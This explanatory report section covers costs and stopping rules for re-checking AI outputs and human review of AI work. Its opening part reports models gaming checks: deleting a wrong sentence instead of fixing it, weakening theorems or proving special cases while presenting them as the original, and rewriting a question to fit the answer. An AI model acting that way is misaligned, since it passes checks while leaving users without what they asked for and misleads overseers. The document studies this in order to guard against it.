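### Satisfying the checker without fixing the fault

A model can pass the check by deleting an error instead of correcting it. If the checker reports that the refund period in the shop's email contradicts the policy, the model might delete the sentence. The email then passes because it contains no false statement, but the customer still doesn't know when the money will arrive. This is more likely in a loop than with a single check, because the model can see from the report exactly what failed.

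*QED* reports that some models, when asked to prove a theorem, added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. The proof itself could be valid, so QED's verifier automatically fails any answer that differs from the original problem in what it proves. The paper doesn't report how often the verifier found such a difference.

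In a related case, Aletheia produced 50 correct proofs of unintended versions of Erdős problems, and its Verifier approved all 50. Feng and colleagues observe that when a question is ambiguous, the agent tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would find that reading obviously wrong.

The worked example in *VeriMath* shows a milder version. The system had written a question asking where a certain curve has a slope of −3, with 0.5 as the official answer. The verifier found that the correct answers were 4 and −4. The model changed the official answer to −4, and the verifier objected that 4 was also correct. The model then kept −4 and added the condition x < 0 to the question. The revised question passed three times in a row.

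A system that writes exam questions can legitimately change the question to fit the answer, because the question is part of what it is writing. That repair isn't legitimate for a support system, where the question comes from the customer. The recheck therefore needs a copy of the original request that the revising model can't alter, and it has to examine the whole answer to see whether the revision removed anything the user needed.

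An answer can pass the check and still not be what the user wanted, because the request was too loose. In one of QED's projects, experts asked for a mathematical function that met a list of conditions. QED returned a function with a complete proof in its first round, and its verifier accepted it. The experts then saw that the function was a degenerate case that their conditions should have excluded. They tightened the conditions, and QED found a function that met the new ones.

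## What re-evaluation costs and when to stop

Checking an answer again takes computation and makes the user wait. It also sends back or withholds some sound answers, and takes up a person's time whenever it refers a case to them. Reducing one of these burdens may not reduce the others. Running two checks at once shortens the wait but saves no computation, and a stricter threshold withholds more sound answers even if each check takes the same computation.

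### How many attempts a request takes

Suppose each attempt passes the check with probability s, whatever happened before, and the system allows at most K attempts, including the first. (A retry cap of two revisions therefore means K = 3.) The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, with probability 1 − s, and the third only if both fail, with probability (1 − s)². The expected number of attempts is

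1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(K−1) = (1 − (1 − s)^K) / s

With a cap of K = 3, a request takes 1.24 attempts on average when s is 0.8 and 2.19 when s is 0.3. The yield, the share of requests that get an answer, is 1 − (1 − s)^K, or 99% and 66% for those values of s. Dividing average attempts by yield gives 1/s attempts per released answer for any K, so a cap limits the attempts on any one request but doesn't lower the average per released answer.

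A retry also tends to cost more than a first attempt. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for AI software agents, multiplies the basic cost by 1 + (rejection rate × extra attempts per rejected output). If checks reject 30% of outputs and each rejected output needs 1.5 more attempts, the multiplier is 1.45. *ACEM* treats this as a lower bound, because on a retry the agent usually also has to read the rejected output and the feedback.

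### A few hard requests use most of the retries

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of passing. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 requests are easy and pass 95% of the time, and 100 are hard and pass 10% of the time. The system allows three attempts:

| Attempt | Requests that reach it | Share that are hard | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10% | 86.5% |
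| Second | 135 | 67% | 38% |
| Third | 83 | 97% | 12% |

Although requests average only 1.22 attempts each, the 100 hard ones account for 171 of the 218 retries. Raising the limit from three attempts to ten would add about 380 attempts for the hard requests and less than one in total for the 900 easy ones.

AI coding agents show a similar pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 four times each on 500 software problems. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. The most expensive runs often reopened and edited the same files, and they were no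 more accurate than runs of intermediate cost.

The models also forecast their own token use poorly. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and the forecasts were usually too low. A trial run may work better. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one run costing 11 cents predicted the cost of a task under other instructions with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without measurement. An operator could use such a run to set a budget for a large task, though a trial run would make little sense for a short email.

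### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth running if the expected loss it avoids is greater than its own cost plus the expected cost of its false alarms:

(1 − p)cL > k + pfA

As before, p is the share of answers that are sound, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. L is the loss avoided by catching one faulty answer, minus the cost of dealing with it. k is the cost of checking one answer, including the delay, and A is the cost of one false alarm.

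These invented figures apply the rule to a casual chat answer, such as a film recommendation, and to a company's financial filing:

| | Casual chat answer | Financial filing |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are faulty | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Loss avoided per catch | $0.02 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the check | $0.002 | $20 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.01 | $200 |
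| **Expected loss avoided** | **$0.0006** | **$1,500** |
| **Expected cost** | **$0.0025** | **$30** |

The check costs about four times what it saves on the chat answer, and would be worthwhile only if more than 20% of such answers were faulty. For the filing, it is worthwhile if more than about one in 1,000 filings is faulty. The rule applies to each request, not to the product as a whole. If the same chat user asks about the dose of a medicine, L is much larger and the check may well be worthwhile.

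The rule also shows when to stop adding checks. If each further check of the filing caught 60% of the remaining faults, the fifth would be the last one worth running. Real checks miss some of the same faults, so later checks would probably catch a smaller share of what remains, and fewer would be worth running.

An operator has to know the fault rate to use the rule, and a wrong estimate can waste a lot of time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and caught every error, so a full check saved time overall when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs were faulty.

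When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it checked everything. Lijo then told the reviewer the rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped.

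Too much checking is also wasteful. In another part of the experiment, a cheaper model's drafts contained no errors. Having Sonnet review them all cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs by itself, with no gain in accuracy. But an operator needs evidence before skipping the check. Lijo calculates that it takes about 67 audited drafts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.5%.

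### How much computation goes into checking

In some AI software systems, reviewing code uses far more tokens than writing the first version. Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenomics*, recorded every model call while ChatDev, a system of cooperating AI agents, carried out 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, and writing the initial code used 8.6%. Review used so many tokens because the agents repeatedly passed the whole program back and forth. The result covers only one system and one model.

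Checking can account for most of the tokens used in review and repair, even when it finds nothing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured AI review and repair of 465 proposed code changes. Review used a median of about 85% of the tokens because it ran on every change, while repair ran only when the reviewers had comments. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the changes.

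The share can be much lower when one agent does the whole job. In Bai and colleagues' study, testing and verification took up about 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rounds of work. The three percentages measure different things, so none is a good default for another system, and operators need to measure their own.

### Rechecks that change nothing

Reasoning models also check themselves while they work, and most of these checks change nothing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in models' working on competition mathematics. Reflection often made up about a third or more of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of the reflection rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' earlier finding about reflection after a first answer.

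Long and colleagues then tried to stop the unnecessary rechecks. When a small classifier detected that a model was starting one, software looked up the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000. If more than 80% of them had changed nothing, the software inserted a sentence telling the model to move on. The researchers compared this selective method with stopping every recheck that the classifier detected:

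| Model | Length, all stopped | Accuracy, all stopped | Length, selective | Accuracy, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 points | −8.6% | +0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-7B | −11.0% | −2.5 points | −7.8% | −0.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 points | −8.9% | +0.6 points |

According to the abstract, the selective method saves up to 20.3% of tokens, but in the detailed results that saving came from stopping every recheck. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

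Stopping all rechecks lowered accuracy, which shows that the rare corrections matter. A recheck that changes the result one time in ten can easily be worth running. The estimate that 85% to 95% of rechecks are unnecessary may also not hold more widely, since the share was only about 70% in the researchers' own collection.

### Withholding answers is not correcting them

A system can become more accurate just by answering less often. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) describes a test of six reliability layers, steps added around a model to make its output more dependable. Self-correction and voting among several outputs withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. The article recommends tracking yield and fixing problems in the initial data extraction before adding more checks.

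In the earlier invented example of 1,000 answers, the check raised accuracy among released answers by 3.9 points, but yield fell to 94.1%, and users received 931 sound answers instead of 950. That trade-off may be worthwhile for refund decisions but not for film recommendations. Judging it requires yield as well as accuracy, because accuracy leaves out the people who received no answer.

### Ways to spend less

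**Running cheap deterministic checks first can reduce the cost of re-evaluation.** If a format rule rejects 10% of outputs, the more expensive checker has 10% fewer to read, but a rule that almost never rejects anything saves almost nothing. Using software to copy text instead of having a model generate it can save more. In a pipeline that Microsoft (2026) describes, software copies known fields straight from the source records, a test confirms that they match, and the model handles only what needs judgment. InfoQ also found that deterministic checks beat paid models. However, rules cover only what someone thought to specify, and a copied field is wrong if the source is wrong.

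Checking only risky or uncertain answers can catch many of the faults with far fewer checks. Suppose the riskiest 20% of answers contain 70% of the faults. A checker with a 60% catch rate would then catch 42% of all faults with a fifth of the checks needed to cover every answer. The other 30% of faults would be released unchecked, including any that the model made confidently.

How much work is saved by checking only doubtful answers depends on how well the system identifies them, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Operators should also check a random sample of the answers they normally skip, or they won't notice when the selection stops working.

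Running checks in parallel shortens the delay. Two checks that take two and three seconds delay an answer by five seconds in sequence, but only three in parallel. The drawback is that the second check runs even when the first would have rejected the answer.

Rechecking only the parts that changed can save work. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) reports that three repairs of AI-written workflows took 12 successful steps instead of the 20 needed for complete reruns, because the system reused eight finished steps. But a change to one part can make an unchanged part wrong. For example, after the refund period is corrected, the expected date in the shop's email may be wrong.

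Digibee, a company whose software connects business systems, limits this danger in its tool for building data pipelines. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) describes how the tool first sorts error messages into genuine faults, temporary failures, gaps in the test environment and false alarms. It sends only genuine faults back for repair, each to the step that caused it. It then runs lightweight checks on the whole pipeline and keeps a repair only if nothing has got worse.

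On cases that Digibee used during development, the new tool cost 49% less than the old one in October and 74% less in November. Local repair was only one of several changes, and the old tool had become more expensive in the meantime, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the design of the checks. On 32 new cases, the researchers found no clear difference in how often the two tools succeeded.

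### When to stop revising

A revise-and-recheck loop needs rules for an answer that keeps failing:

- Stop at a fixed cap. In the example of easy and hard requests, only 12% of third attempts pass, so there is little reason to allow many more.
- Stop if a version repeats an earlier one, which happened in most of the failed runs that Jiang and colleagues examined.
- Stop if the list of faults is no longer getting shorter. Digibee's tool does this, with a cap of five cycles.

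The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) recommends comparing repair of a failed answer with fresh attempts on the same budget. If fresh attempts do better, the system should discard the failed answer.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turn the decision into a formula. Let q be the chance that the current version is right, with r the fix rate and b the breakage rate, as before. One more revision changes the chance of a right answer by

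(1 − q)r − qb

so the system should stop once q reaches r/(r + b). That threshold was about 95% in the most favorable setting they tested and 29% in a stress test with a deliberately mismatched prompt. The same level of confidence can therefore be a reason to continue in one system and to stop in another.

The researchers estimated q from eight verdicts on each version, and r and b from up to 300 labeled revisions. They also tested a simpler rule that keeps the earlier version unless a new one gets at least five more approvals out of eight. These are the shares of mathematics answers that were right at the end:

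| Rule | Favorable setting | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Always revise five times | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| Stop by the formula | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| Keep the earlier version unless the new one is clearly better | 81.0% | 74.2% |

Revising five times regardless of the verdicts worked best in one setting and very badly in the other. In the stress test, stopping when most of the verdicts were favorable left 69.0% of answers right, so an operator can avoid most of the damage without estimating anything. The formula also failed badly with a checker that could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, leaving 22.3% of answers right, compared with 80.3% without revision and 79.3% under the rule that favors the earlier version. All the models were small and old, so the comparison between rules is more useful than the percentages.

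### Refusing or calling a person

If the loop stops without an acceptable answer, the system can usually just refuse when the request is for a film recommendation. A financial filing still has to be submitted, so the system should send its best version to an accountant with a list of its remaining faults.

People often miss errors when they check an AI system's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Although the instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults (39%) that passed those checks. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

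Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. The average time spent was 10.8 minutes on tasks where the fault was fixed and 5.8 minutes on tasks where it wasn't. Participants readily recognized faults when a failed check came with a comment explaining the problem. An escalated answer should therefore come with a description of the specific fault and the evidence for it, because a general request to review the answer is closer to the hidden-fault condition.

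Better tools help reviewers in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases worked faster and made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three legal requirements when an AI assistant pointed them to evidence. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display of an agent's work made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

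Human review also takes a lot of time. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks, in which experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. If an expert reviews everything, even a perfect model that answers instantly can make the work at most 3.7 times faster.

Referring 1% of 100,000 answers a day to human reviewers, at five minutes each, would take 83 hours of work a day and need more than ten full-time reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because AI agents produce more. False alarms use up that capacity on sound answers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so a checker that refers too many sound answers could also make reviewers more likely to miss the faulty ones.
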